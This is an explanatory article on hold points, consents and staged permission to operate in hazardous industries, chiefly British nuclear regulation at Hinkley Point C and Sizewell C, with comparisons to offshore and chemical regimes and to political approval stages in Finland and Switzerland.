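# Hold points, consents and staged permission to operate in hazardous industries

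## What staged permission is and why it is used

Staged permission is a way of regulating dangerous industries. A company may not begin a hazardous activity, or move it to the next stage, until an outside body has examined the safety evidence and allowed the work to go ahead. Governments use it for sites such as nuclear power stations, offshore oil and gas installations and major chemical sites. Each point where the company must wait for permission is called a permission stage, and a system of regulation built on these stages is called a permissioning regime.

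A regulator can control a hazardous activity in broadly three ways. It can let companies proceed and punish those that cause harm, inspect the work continuously and order changes, or forbid the activity until it has given permission. These approaches differ most in what happens when the regulator does not act. If it is slow, short of staff or undecided, a company that needs permission must wait, while one that faces only inspection or punishment can continue working. Requiring permission therefore makes the company demonstrate safety and bear much of the burden of delay. The regulator's job is also harder, because it must employ people who can judge a plant before it has any operating record.

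Regulators usually mix the three. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees nuclear sites in Great Britain, explains in *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) that it sets permission stages during a project and also assigns inspectors to the site for as long as the licence lasts. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the general regulator of workplace safety, requires prior permission only for a small class of work, so most workplaces never go through a permission stage. HSE's *Permissioning and licensing* gives as examples work that could kill several people in a single event or a linked series of events, and work that could cause widespread and significant harm to human health.

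### The basic vocabulary

The duty holder is the company legally responsible for the hazard, whether a nuclear licensee, an offshore operator or owner, or the operator of a chemical site. The regulator is the outside body that gives or withholds permission. The duty holder remains responsible when the regulator gives permission. Three companies hold the licences for the British nuclear power stations now operating, being defuelled or under construction. *The United Kingdom's Tenth National Report* (2026), which ONR prepared for the energy department, DESNZ, places primary responsibility for safety on those companies.

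A safety case is the duty holder's documented argument, with evidence, that a given activity on a given plant is safe enough. It is specific to the step. A case for pouring a reactor's foundations deals with ground conditions and the strength of the structure, while a case for starting the reactor has to cover how the fuel, the cooling systems and the operators will behave. Companies that run large chemical sites send the regulator a comparable document, the safety report.

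A hold point is a defined point in a project that the duty holder may not pass until the regulator releases it. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023) uses the term both for points based on legal powers in the site licence and for those set by the company's own procedures.

A licence determines who may carry out an activity and where. A British nuclear site licence covers one company and one defined site, and nobody may install or operate a reactor there without it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can grant the licence long before building starts, once it is satisfied with the company's organisation, its working arrangements and the suitability of the site. The company does not need a completed safety case for construction at that stage.

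A consent is a formal written permission for a specified activity, issued under a licence condition or a regulation. A company can hold a valid site licence for years and still have no right to load fuel without a consent.

With a notification, the duty holder tells the regulator what it intends to do, and the regulator may object. One example is the design notification required by *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015). The operator of a planned production installation must send the regulator details of the design before it submits its field development plan, the proposal for exploiting the oil or gas field. The regulator can raise concerns while the design can still change, but the operator does not need formal acceptance at this stage.

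A duty to supply information can also exist without a permissioning regime. British rules on nuclear safeguards, the accounting that guards against diversion of nuclear material to weapons, require operators to send ONR information at set times during construction and commissioning. ONR's *Regulatory Permissioning* (2023) states that these rules do not create a permissioning regime. The distinction is not clear-cut, however, because an operator needs ONR's written consent to amend any part of its accounting plan that ONR has approved.

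The labels vary between documents. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes international nuclear safety standards, treats "licence", "authorization" and "permit" as synonyms in its general guide of 2010, *SSG-12 Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations*. HSE issues licences for activities such as stripping asbestos. ONR also uses "notification" for a formal letter from the regulator to the company, rather than the reverse. What the company may do if it receives no answer is a more reliable test than the label.

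### Three reasons for asking first

Some hazards arrive suddenly, at a step that everyone can identify in advance. Before fuel reaches the site, a nuclear power station under construction has the dangers of any large building site, such as falls, cranes and high voltages. Loading the fuel and bringing the reactor to first criticality, when its chain reaction first sustains itself, creates a different kind of danger within days or weeks. The same is true of an offshore installation when its operator admits oil and gas. Such steps are natural points for the regulator to stop the work. The plant is complete and the hazard is still absent, so the only decision left is whether to introduce it.

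Chemical sites fit this pattern less well because a company can build up its stock of a dangerous substance gradually. Where a process has no obvious threshold, rule-makers have to set one. In the British rules, one of the permission stages applies to modifications that change the site's inventory of dangerous substances.

Another reason for acting beforehand is that some harm is irreversible. A fine or an award of damages can deter a careless company and compensate some of its victims, but it cannot bring back the dead or quickly clean a contaminated district, and the sum may exceed what the company can pay. An inspector can stop dangerous work before anyone is hurt, but only if the fault can be detected in time. Running a reactor at power causes some permanent changes even when nothing goes wrong. Its core and nearby metalwork become radioactive, and repairs that a welder could have done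 by hand beforehand may need remote tools.

The case for several stages rests on what ONR calls "the foreclosure of options", in which early choices close off safer designs later. A single permission just before fuel loading would be enough if irreversible harm were the only concern, but it would come too late to keep those options open. British law requires a duty holder to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means that it must adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The cost of reducing a risk rises as a project proceeds, even if the risk stays the same, so a measure that the law would have required early on may no longer be required later.

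In an invented example, an engineer notices that one fire could disable both of a plant's backup power supplies because they share a room. Suppose that separating them would avoid harm worth £5 million over the life of the plant, and that the regulator treats a cost of more than ten times the benefit, here £50 million, as grossly disproportionate. At the design stage, a second room costs £1 million, and the company plainly has to provide it. Once the walls are up, the same change requires demolition and costs £200 million, so the company can argue that the law no longer requires it. The fire risk is unchanged, but the company has escaped the obligation by building first, perhaps without meaning to.

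### Why construction needs permission before there is any fuel

This explains why ONR may control construction, installation and inactive commissioning (testing a plant that holds no nuclear material), although it accepts that these stages may pose no immediate nuclear or radiological hazard. Controlling them lets ONR judge early whether the company will have reduced the risks far enough by the time the hazard is real. ONR adds that early control weakens "negative" or "reverse" risk arguments, by which it presumably means claims, like the one in the example, that fixing a finished plant would cost too much.

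Construction also matters because later work can hide defects. Once a contractor has poured concrete around steel reinforcement, an inspector can no longer see whether the steel is in the right place, and a defect may stay harmless until an earthquake or an accident loads the structure years later. ONR reasons that poorly conceived or badly executed construction could affect nuclear safety when the installation is operating, so the company must hold a licence by the time nuclear safety-related construction begins. This typically starts with the first structural concrete, or the first structural components, of a building that matters to nuclear safety, such as the one that will house the reactor. The company also needs a pre-construction safety report to justify the work. It can clear the ground and put up non-nuclear buildings earlier, without a licence, and HSE regulates the ordinary safety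 of that work.

However, a permission stage keeps options open only if it comes before the choice that matters. Companies fix many choices on paper or in purchase contracts well before construction starts, so a regulator who first closely examines a design just before construction may already be late.

### Origins in three accidents

Each of the three regimes took shape after a disaster. In October 1957 a fire in the core of a reactor at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England, released radioactive material over the surrounding countryside. ONR dates the requirement for a licence to the early 1960s, when Parliament set up Britain's first legal regimes for nuclear safety and third-party liability. British nuclear law has therefore linked prior permission to compensation from the beginning, and an applicant still needs approved liability cover before ONR grants a licence.

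The offshore regime dates from the Piper Alpha disaster of July 1988, when explosions and fire destroyed the North Sea platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended thoroughly rebuilding offshore safety law. Barrell (1992) described how Parliament began by bringing the existing offshore rules under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which provided a legal basis for replacing them with goal-setting regulations. These state the result a company must achieve and let the company choose the means. Allison (1995), then chief executive of HSE's Offshore Safety Division, also presented flexible goal-setting law as a foundation of the new regime. This kind of law makes a safety case close to indispensable, because an inspector who has no detailed rule to check a valve against needs the company to explain why that valve is good enough for that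 platform.

European rules on major chemical accidents go back to July 1976, when a plant near Seveso in northern Italy released a cloud containing dioxin over nearby towns. The European Community adopted its first directive on major accident hazards in 1982. Britain's present rules, the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH), derive from it.

### The sequence of stages

The IAEA's 2010 guide sets out the general sequence for a nuclear installation: siting, design, construction, commissioning, operation and decommissioning, after which the regulator releases the site from control. *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations* (2026), the IAEA's draft revision of the guide, states that the regulator should be able to reject a location on safety grounds at the siting stage. It also describes how the applicant submits a basic design before construction and how, in some countries,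 the regulator then freezes that design, so that the company cannot change it without a further review. The draft makes clear that "construction" can include manufacture away from the site.

In practice, one stage may start before the previous one has finished, a single stage may contain several hold points, and a country may merge stages. The United States, for instance, offers a combined licence for building and conditionally operating a reactor, with the checks that the finished plant must meet (known as ITAAC) fixed in advance. In its 2010 guide, the IAEA warned that merging construction, commissioning and operation in one licence puts considerable pressure on the regulator, who must then rely on rigorous inspection to keep control. The IAEA envisages that a regulator may still keep hold points at fuel loading and at increases in power. Merging the licences removes some of the paperwork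 between stages but does not change the physical steps at which the hazard arises.

British chemical and offshore law require operators to wait for the regulator at different stages. Under regulation 9 of COMAH, *Requirements relating to the preparation of safety reports*, a chemical operator may not start construction, start operation or make a modification that changes the inventory of dangerous substances until it has received the regulator's conclusions on the relevant report. Those conclusions are not strictly a consent. HSE's *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)* describes a separate duty on the regulator to prohibit operation where safety measures are seriously deficient. An offshore operator can build after a design notification, but the regulator must accept the safety case before the installation may operate. The offshore regime relies on early comment to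 stop a poor design from becoming fixed, and the operator bears the risk of building something that the regulator will not accept.

Implied permission also differs from silence, because the licensee must still receive a letter from ONR before proceeding. The letter may merely acknowledge the proposal or state that ONR intends no formal action. If ONR instead says that it will assess the proposal, the licensee's procedures should keep the work on hold until ONR is content. For major offshore changes, Oil and Gas UK Environmental Legislation's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case* states that the regulator must accept a material revision of the safety case before the change takes effect.

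The table shows, for each stage, whether silence from the regulator lets work proceed in Great Britain.

| Stage | Nuclear site | Offshore production installation | High-inventory chemical site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and site preparation | Yes, for design work, ground clearance and non-nuclear buildings | Yes, once the operator has sent the design notification | Yes; the first COMAH barrier comes at construction |
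| Start of construction | No, where ONR has set a hold point, typically at the first safety-related structural concrete | Yes; the safety case regime requires no acceptance before building | No; the operator waits for the regulator's conclusions |
| Arrival of the hazard and start of operation | No; typical hold points cover bringing fuel to the site and first criticality | No; the regulator must first accept the safety case | No; the operator waits for the regulator's conclusions |
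| Later changes to the plant | No, for changes subject to a hold point; yes, for minor changes that the licensee's procedures let it make alone | No, for material changes; yes, for revisions that need no acceptance | No, for modifications that change the inventory of dangerous substances |

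## Choosing hold points and deciding a request on a British nuclear site

British law sets few stopping points in advance for a licensed nuclear project. The site licence gives ONR powers to create them, and ONR decides for each project where work must stop and how formal the permission to continue must be. At Hinkley Point C in Somerset, it made different choices for two identical reactors.

### The conditions that control stages

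ONR normally attaches 36 standard conditions to a site licence. They range from fencing the site and training staff to disposing of radioactive waste, and ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) reproduces them in full. Most are goal-setting, so the licensee must write and follow its own procedures for meeting them. The term for these procedures in the conditions is "arrangements".

Condition 19 covers the construction and installation of new plant. The licensee's arrangements must divide the work into stages "where appropriate". ONR can require the licensee to get its consent before starting the work or moving from one stage to the next. ONR can also order the work to stop, and the licensee then needs ONR's consent to restart.

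Condition 20 covers changes to the plant's design during construction. The licensee must classify each change by its importance for safety, and ONR can again require consent between stages. The condition contains no separate power to halt work, presumably because condition 19 already provides one.

Condition 21 covers commissioning. Except for testing, the licensee may not operate a plant until it has completed the relevant commissioning stage and considered both the results and a safety case that includes every modification since construction began. ONR can call for that safety case and forbid operation until it consents. Condition 22 extends staged control to modifications and experiments on existing plant.

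Condition 35 governs decommissioning and lets ONR order the work to begin as well as to stop. Condition 36 covers changes to the company's organisation, such as cuts to engineering staff, which can weaken safety even if the plant stays the same. The company must classify and justify these changes in advance. ONR can halt a reorganisation, but the condition does not provide for consents between stages.

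A few other conditions create hold points. Condition 4 lets ONR require its consent before nuclear material for a new installation first reaches the site. Condition 30 lets it require consent before a plant restarts after a periodic shutdown. ONR's *Consent to Start up the Sizewell B Reactor* (2026) covers one such restart. Condition 15 requires periodic reviews of the safety case.

### The six primary powers

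The conditions give ONR six primary powers, which bind every licensee.

| Power | What ONR does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Names the activity, stage or document to which a requirement applies | Naming a construction stage that may not begin without consent |
| Consent | Allows a specified activity to go ahead | Bringing nuclear fuel to a new installation for the first time |
| Approval | Accepts a document, which the licensee may not then alter without further approval | The terms of reference of the licensee's nuclear safety committee |
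| Direction | Orders the licensee to act or to stop | Halting construction, or shutting down a plant |
| Agreement | Allows a limited departure from a rule or timetable | Suspending an approved operating rule temporarily |
| Notification | Sends formal notice that triggers a duty | Calling for the safety case before a new plant operates |

A specification usually creates the hold point and a consent releases it. An approval fixes the contents of a document rather than stopping an activity, so any change needs further approval. In September 2025, NNB GenCo, the company building Hinkley Point C, had to ask for approval even to amend its safety committee's terms of reference (ONR, 2026). ONR may also modify or withdraw a consent after granting it.

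### Derived powers and lighter controls

The licensee can also write into its arrangements that it will not start certain work until ONR responds. ONR calls the control this gives it a derived power. ONR and the licensee must both be content with the wording, and the licensee can update it after consulting ONR. The licensee has good reason to offer derived powers, since ONR can use its primary powers if the arrangements give it too little control.

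Some of the names overlap. An "agreement" under a primary power is a narrow concession, while an agreement under a derived power is a common way of releasing an important hold point. The paragraph number helps to tell them apart. According to ONR's *Commencement of construction of the pumping station at Hinkley Point C*, NNB GenCo needed ONR's agreement under condition 19(1) to start building the pumping station. Paragraph 1 requires the licensee to have arrangements, which points to a derived power. The power to demand consent is in paragraph 4.

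ONR usually exercises either type of power through a licence instrument, a formal document that an authorised official issues. For less significant work, it can release a hold point by email, by ordinary letter or in the minutes of a meeting, which it calls "enhanced implementation management and control". At the lowest level, ONR receives the safety submission for information only and the licensee proceeds under its own arrangements.

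Primary powers have the greatest legal force, and a licensee that disobeys one commits an offence under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. Derived powers have no statutory basis, although a licensee that ignores one may still breach its licence by failing to implement its arrangements. Derived powers are easier to adapt, whereas ONR considers the rules for placing and releasing primary hold points inflexible and often unnecessary.

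Switching to a derived power may save little time if ONR still exercises it through a licence instrument, because that requires a full assessment report and an independent check. Dropping the licence instrument saves more time, because ONR can then justify its decision in a short record, sometimes on the strength of an inspection alone. The public may learn less as a result, since a full report explains the decision in far more detail than an inspection summary.

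### How ONR chooses the level of control

The lead inspector considers the hazard, the complexity and novelty of the work, the margins of safety and the capability of the equipment. The inspector also considers the effect on the plant's main safety systems, how far safety depends on people acting correctly, and the licensee's past record. ONR does not score or weight these factors, so the choice is a matter of judgement.

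An inspection alone may be enough if the licensee will mostly follow existing arrangements, or if safety depends mainly on procedures and operators. It may also be enough for work that is neither novel nor very hazardous, or for work that repeats what ONR has already permitted, in which case the inspection can concentrate on the differences. ONR also allows for urgent cases.

### A request from start to release

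The licensee normally sets out its upcoming hold points in a site-wide schedule, often called a hold-point control plan. Each entry lists the person accountable, the documents ONR will receive and the target date for release. The licensee and ONR both use the plan to arrange staff. The licensee can propose its own hold points.

Before any formal request, the lead inspector meets the licensee to understand the activity, its hazards and the evidence being prepared. During this stage, which ONR calls early engagement, the inspector decides whether the work needs a regulatory hold point and which specialists should examine it. ONR typically advises licensees to plan on three months for permission, but this is not a deadline, and the time depends on the scope and quality of the submission.

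The licensee then has to satisfy its own reviewers, including the nuclear safety committee that condition 13 requires. The committee must have at least seven members, and at least five must attend each meeting, including at least one who is independent of the licensee's operation. The committee only advises, but a licensee that intends to reject its advice must tell ONR why. Many licensees also have an internal regulator, a team that checks the project separately from the people running it.

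The licensee should submit the safety case only after its final internal committee has cleared it. ONR expects licensees to schedule submission early enough to keep ONR's review off the critical path, the chain of tasks that sets the project's finishing date.

ONR's specialists sample the evidence according to risk rather than checking every calculation. Inspectors may also visit the site to see whether the people and equipment are ready. The lead inspector draws the findings together in a project assessment report, which recommends whether to give permission. Another inspector checks the work before an authorised official accepts the report and issues the licence instrument, usually with a covering letter.

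ONR has an additional procedure for exceptional cases, such as a decision the licensee is likely to challenge or one that raises risk temporarily to reduce it later. The decision-maker sends the unsigned report to colleagues, who normally have five working days to state in writing whether they support the decision. To avoid "group-think", ONR does not allow them to confer. All of them must support the decision, and a director can convene a panel if they disagree.

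### Hinkley Point C Unit 1: a formal consent

A reactor pressure vessel is the steel container that holds the reactor's core. Each one at Hinkley Point C weighs about 500 tonnes. NNB GenCo classes it as a high integrity component, meaning the plant's design makes no provision for its failure and nobody can show that the consequences would be tolerable. The safety case therefore depends on unusually strong evidence about the vessel's materials, manufacture and inspection.

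Moving an empty vessel into an unfinished reactor building mainly endangers workers and equipment. In ONR's *LC 19(4) Consent* (2025), the project inspector wrote that these risks alone would probably not have justified a licence instrument. ONR used one because several matters had been unresolved in November 2022, when it allowed the Unit 1 vessel to leave Framatome's works in France under its lighter form of control. Some work supporting the claims about the vessel's integrity was incomplete, there had been quality shortfalls at the factory, and investigators had yet to establish whether irregularities in Japan Steel Works' records for some nuclear forgings affected the vessel. ONR also wanted to publish the basis for its confidence in such an important component.

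The regulator therefore specified in July 2023 that NNB GenCo must obtain consent before starting to install the vessel, a step the company had designated hold point 2.2.11. The activity requiring consent began when the vessel left its on-site store, so the company could not move it most of the way and then ask permission for the final lift.

In April 2023, NNB GenCo began defining what it would need to prove, and it eventually set itself 26 expectations. Its hold point panel reviewed the evidence in July and August 2024. The internal regulator added three actions, and the nuclear safety committee spent 90 minutes on the hold point in September before all its members supported release. ONR staff observed the panel's August meeting and the committee's September meeting. The formal request followed in October.

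ONR's structural specialists examined 20 points that NNB GenCo had not closed when the vessel left the factory. They accepted that six could stay open because the remaining work did not affect installation and would finish before a later commissioning test. They also reviewed 64 findings from ONR's earlier assessment of the reactor design, 15 of which ONR had agreed to defer because the related work came after installation.

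On site, inspectors looked at the crane, the temporary lifting structures, and the controls on access and cleanliness in the reactor building. They had also spent months following up a problem with the vessel's support ring, which had led to steel reinforcement being cut to make the ring fit. ONR also checked the security plan and the contractors' risk assessments.

Twelve of NNB GenCo's own actions were still open when it applied. It planned to close them in the four weeks before the move and to update ONR on each. ONR intended to issue the consent about a week before the target date. This timing let it assess the case while the last preparations continued, and withhold consent if they fell behind schedule. ONR gave consent in November 2024.

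### Unit 2: release after one readiness inspection

ONR used what it calls flexible permissioning for the second vessel. ONR's *Regulator streamline approvals process for Hinkley Point C Unit 2 reactor installation* describes a single readiness inspection. In May 2026 inspectors examined the lifting arrangements, the vessel's condition in storage and the readiness of the building, and found no shortfalls. According to ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2026), the inspector advised on four sensitive tasks in the lift plan, and the company made improvements during the inspection.

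ONR had also inspected NNB GenCo's arrangements for releasing the vessel from the factory earlier, in October 2025, without attaching a permission stage. The inspector followed the manufacturing and test records for one of the vessel's eight nozzles. A month later ONR checked whether the company had learned from earlier events during steam generator installation, and rated its arrangements satisfactory.

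ONR justified the lighter approach by its confidence in the licensee's arrangements after Unit 1. The successful Unit 1 installation is good evidence of how NNB GenCo plans and controls a lift, although the second lift differed. The Unit 1 plan relied on a temporary gantry outside the building, whereas Envirotec's *Colossal crane lifts second reactor into place at Hinkley Point C* (2026) described the site's giant land-based crane hoisting the Unit 2 vessel. The first installation is much weaker evidence about the steel in the second vessel, which has its own forgings and welds. The factory inspection provides more direct evidence about that steel.

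ONR planned to time its consent for Unit 1 according to progress on the open actions, but it gave permission for Unit 2 without waiting for NNB GenCo to finish its preparations. It relied on the company's own hold point process and internal regulator to stop the Unit 2 lift if necessary.

ONR states that the Unit 2 process took "a much shorter space of time" but does not give a duration for either unit. For Unit 1, less than two months passed between the formal request in October 2024 and the consent in November. This was within the usual three-month planning period, though both sides had known for some 15 months that consent would be necessary. For Unit 2, *Second Reactor Pressure Vessel Arrives At Hinkley Point C From France* (Dalton, 2026) dated the vessel's arrival to 11 January 2026, and Envirotec reported it in place by 2 June. Those dates do not show when NNB GenCo asked for permission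 or when ONR gave it.

The saving may therefore have been mostly in preparation and inspectors' time, not in the company's wait for an answer. This matters because British regulators are under pressure to speed up, and a lighter procedure shortens a project only if the project would otherwise have been waiting for the regulator. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reported that the regulators told ministers in September 2026 how they were changing their processes.

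### Sizewell C: a licence without permission to build

ONR intends to apply what it learned at Hinkley Point C to Sizewell C in Suffolk, which will use the same reactor design. Experience with the design should carry over, but Sizewell C Ltd is a separate licensee and will have to establish its own record.

The company applied for a site licence in June 2020. By July 2022 ONR had concluded that the application met almost all its requirements, including those on organisation and site suitability. It still withheld the licence because of the shareholders' agreement and the company's rights over the land.

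A licensee must control its site for as long as the hazard lasts. ONR notes that a power station may need secure rights to its land for several hundred years if its owner postpones decommissioning. A licensee with a parent company must also have independent authority over the site, which is presumably why the shareholders' agreement mattered. Once the company had resolved both issues, ONR reassessed those areas, checked that nothing since 2022 had undermined its other findings, and granted the licence in May 2024.

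ONR said at the time that the licence did not permit nuclear-related construction. Under the licence, ONR could require Sizewell C Ltd to ask permission before starting that work and before later stages. ONR sees an advantage in granting licences early, because a company then has to develop its plans under the licence conditions.

The licence also came before the investors had committed their money. Sizewell C's *Second Annual Sustainability Report reveals progress* places the final investment decision in 2025/26. In October 2026 workers were still digging a trench for an underground wall to keep water out of the site, according to an article republished in nuclear-news' *The secret purpose of Sizewell C* (2026). Engineers expected to pump the enclosed ground dry and cap it with concrete around 2029, which suggests that the main nuclear buildings were still years away. The Public Accounts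 Committee's *Sizewell C* (2026) gives 2039 as the expected date of full operation, 15 years after the licence.

### Common failures and their signs

A licensee under time pressure may submit a safety case before it is ready, and ONR's specialists can then waste weeks on material that later changes. Signs of an unready case include documents that have not been through the nuclear safety committee and open actions without owners or completion dates, especially if they affect the activity in question. A licensee can still apply with actions open. NNB GenCo had 12 when it applied to install the first vessel, but it had scheduled each one for completion before the move. When a programme is urgent, ONR sometimes accepts mature drafts so that its specialists can become familiar with them. It gives no formal feedback until the final version arrives, because early comments could influence the licensee's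 internal review.

ONR needs to speak up early if it suspects that a company is about to rule out a safer option, but early engagement carries a similar risk. If inspectors meet the company too often or in large numbers, the company may mistake their interest for acceptance, and the inspectors may lose some of their independence. Warning signs include meetings without an agreed purpose, a design document that justifies a choice by citing an inspector's remark, and an internal committee that waits for ONR's opinion before forming its own.

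The Unit 1 vessel also shows that a hold point can come after the choice that matters. By the time ONR considered its installation, Framatome had already built the vessel, and it had been on the site since 2023. Control before a vessel leaves the factory comes closer to that choice, but still after the forging and welding.

Large purchase orders placed before the relevant hold point are therefore worth investigating. ONR also watches for companies that divide a project into packages too small to need permission, and for low-risk preparatory work that limits later choices. Repeatedly postponing unresolved findings is another warning sign, although there can be good reasons for it, as with the 15 design findings at Hinkley Point C.

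Reactor vessels take so long to make that a buyer may order one before any licensee exists, and Condition 19 cannot stop that order. ONR instead asks the buyer to write access to the suppliers into its contracts, and prefers it to have its quality arrangements independently certified. The future licensee still takes a commercial risk, because it will have to show that a vessel it did not order is fit to install.

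## Parliamentary and political decisions in nuclear permitting

Ministers decide whether Britain should have a particular nuclear plant, mainly through planning law, while ONR decides whether the company can build and run it safely. A minister gave Sizewell C planning consent in July 2022, almost two years before ONR granted its site licence. In Finland and Switzerland, the political decision is a separate permission stage that a company must pass before it can get permission to build.

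### Why some states ask two questions

Engineers can test whether a cooling system would survive an earthquake, but not whether a country should accept a reactor's waste, depend on a foreign supplier or spend the money on wind farms instead. These are choices between interests, and the usual argument is that elected politicians should make them because voters can dismiss them. Keeping these choices separate from the safety assessment also protects the regulator. If it had to weigh the need for electricity against the strength of a pressure vessel, it might accept a weaker vessel in a shortage.

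Finland's new Nuclear Energy Act, which parliament passed in June 2026, treats benefit to society and safety as separate principles. Section 7 of the adopted text, Eduskunta's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle ydinenergialaiksi ja siihen liittyviksi laeiksi* (2026), requires the use of nuclear energy to serve the overall good of society, and section 8 requires it to be safe.

A late political decision can draw on more evidence about a nuclear facility than an early one, but a refusal then costs the company more because it has already spent the money. The Swedish company SKB applied in 2011 to build a repository for spent nuclear fuel at Forsmark. The government waited for the safety regulator's advice, which came in 2018, and approved the project in January 2022. A refusal would have wasted more than a decade of SKB's work. In Austria, voters rejected the Zwentendorf nuclear power station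 in 1978, after it had been built.

In the United States, neither Congress nor the president approves individual reactors. People who simply do not want a plant must therefore present their case to the federal regulator as a safety or environmental objection, or try to persuade their state government to block it.

### The Finnish decision-in-principle

Under the Nuclear Energy Act of 1987, which the new Act is due to replace on 1 January 2027, a company that wants to build a reactor first asks the government for a decision-in-principle, a finding that the project serves the overall good of society. The company may put forward several designs and more than one site.

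STUK, the Finnish nuclear regulator, then makes a preliminary safety assessment. It looks for any reason why the plant could not meet Finnish requirements, but it does not certify a design. The host municipality's council also votes on the project, and the government cannot approve it if the council objects. Neighbouring municipalities can only comment.

If both answers are favourable, ministers weigh the country's need for the energy, the site's suitability, the environmental effects, and the plans for fuel and waste. If they approve the project, the decision goes to parliament, which can uphold or annul it but cannot amend it. The company must later obtain a construction licence and an operating licence from the government, and STUK makes its full safety assessments at those stages. The decision-in-principle does not oblige the government to grant either licence.

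Parliament's vote was constitutionally unusual from the start because it gave legislators the last word on an executive decision. Perustuslakivaliokunta (2026), parliament's Constitutional Law Committee, noted in its opinion on the new Act that this was one reason the 1987 Act had to pass as an exception to the constitution. Parliament used this power in 1993, when it annulled the government's approval of a fifth Finnish reactor by 107 votes to 90.

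### Olkiluoto 3: approval before the choice of reactor

The power company TVO tried again in November 2000. Its application covered several reactor designs and two possible sites, Olkiluoto and Loviisa. The government approved it in January 2002 by ten votes to six, and parliament upheld the decision that May by 107 to 92. The Greens left the governing coalition in protest.

TVO chose the Olkiluoto site in October 2003 and ordered the reactor, a Franco-German design called the EPR, two months later. Members of parliament had therefore approved the plant without knowing its final site, supplier or contract price. The government granted the construction licence in February 2005. Parliament's approval lasted through every change of government until Olkiluoto 3 began regular operation in 2023, about 14 years later than TVO had planned.

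### Hanhikivi 1: approval without a plant

In July 2010 the Finnish parliament upheld approvals for two more reactors, TVO's Olkiluoto 4 and Fennovoima's Hanhikivi 1. Finnish industrial firms and local utilities had founded Fennovoima with the German energy group E.ON. The Hanhikivi approval passed by 121 votes to 71. STUK had reported in 2009 that none of the designs then on offer met every Finnish requirement without modification.

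E.ON, the only Fennovoima shareholder with experience of running reactors, decided to leave in 2012. Fennovoima turned to Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, which agreed in December 2013 to supply the reactor and take a 34% stake. The 2010 approval did not cover Rosatom's design, so Fennovoima had to ask for a supplementary decision. The government approved it in September 2014 by ten votes to seven, and the Greens again left the coalition. Parliament upheld it that December by 115 to 74.

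After Russia annexed Crimea in the spring of 2014, the Finnish government made it a condition that owners from the European Union or the European Free Trade Association hold at least 60% of Fennovoima. The company struggled to meet this condition. In the summer of 2015 it presented a little-known Croatian investor, but the economic affairs ministry did not accept that the investor was genuinely European-owned. The Finnish energy company Fortum then agreed to buy a stake.

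Fennovoima applied for its construction licence on 30 June 2015, the last day the decision-in-principle allowed. Almost seven years later, STUK had still not completed its safety assessment, largely because the company and its supplier were late with the documents. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the economic affairs minister, Mika Lintilä, ruled out proposing a licence. Fennovoima cancelled the Rosatom contract in early May, citing the supplier's delays and the added risks of the war, and withdrew its application later that month.

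Hanhikivi 1 was not built, although Parliament never revoked its approval and STUK, the Finnish nuclear regulator, never found the plant unsafe. Olkiluoto 4 was not built either, because the government refused to extend the deadline on its approval and TVO let the approval lapse in 2015. Of the three reactors that passed the Finnish political stage under the 1987 Act, only Olkiluoto 3 has been built.

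### The 2026 reform

Finland's government submitted its bill for a new nuclear energy Act in March 2026. World Nuclear News' *Finland looks to reform nuclear energy legislation* described the bill's aims as faster projects, more predictable costs and easier use of small modular reactors, which manufacturers intend to build in series. The Finnish parliament, the Eduskunta, passed the bill on 17 June by 126 votes to 61.

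The new Act keeps the decision-in-principle in a reduced form. Talousvaliokunta (2026), parliament's Economic Affairs Committee, explained in its report on the bill that ministers will judge the overall good of society without a detailed review of the site or the technology. STUK will examine those separately. For plants of up to 50 megawatts of heat, the economic affairs ministry will decide alone. Parliament will receive the government's decision as a report and can debate the decision but not annul it. Perustuslakivaliokunta, the Constitutional Law Committee, found that this fits the constitution's division of powers, so the Act did not need to pass as an exception to the constitution.

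The municipality keeps its veto, but at a later stage. The company will need the municipality's consent before an application for a construction licence can proceed, whatever the size of the plant. The municipality can also block a plant through its control of local land-use planning. The full environmental impact assessment moves to the construction stage as well, although the ministry must make a broader environmental assessment before the decision-in-principle.

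| | Finland, 1987 Act | Finland, new Act | Switzerland, general licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Government | Government, or the ministry for small plants | Government |
| Parliament's part | Upholds or annuls | Receives a report | Must approve; voters can then demand a referendum |
| Local veto | Yes, at this stage | Yes, before the construction licence application | No |
| Safety evidence at this stage | Regulator's preliminary assessment | No detailed review of site or design | Regulator's review of the site and outline design |

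STUK supported the reform in its statement on the draft, *Säteilyturvakeskuksen lausunto hallituksen esityksestä ydinenergialaiksi ja eräiksi siihen liittyviksi laeiksi* (2025). Johannes Yrttiaho, a Left Alliance member of the Economic Affairs Committee, opposed it in a formal dissent, *Vastalause* (2026). He argued that the government would now judge the good of society without a vote in parliament, the host municipality's opinion or STUK's preliminary assessment. He also called the 50-megawatt limit largely arbitrary, since every fission reactor carries nuclear risks.

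Yrttiaho was right that ministers will know less when they decide, but the municipality will know more because it will vote on a particular plant at a particular place. The change also moves some risk back to the company, which could win the government's approval, pay for site studies and then lose the local vote.

Estonia's parliament passed the country's first nuclear energy law by 63 votes to 10. Members had amended it to require parliament's approval for any decision to build a nuclear plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Estonia's Parliament passes new nuclear energy law*.

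### Switzerland: a licence that voters can reject

In Switzerland, a company needs a general licence before it can obtain a licence to build a nuclear plant. The Nuclear Energy Act of 2003 lets the government grant the general licence, which fixes the plant's site, purpose and main features. Parliament must approve it, and opponents can then force a national referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days. The decision is explicitly political, because even an applicant that meets every requirement in the Act has no legal right to a general licence.

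No new power station has completed this procedure. Energy companies applied for three general licences in 2008, and the safety regulator, ENSI, judged all three sites suitable in 2010. The government suspended the applications days after the Fukushima accident of March 2011, and the companies later withdrew them.

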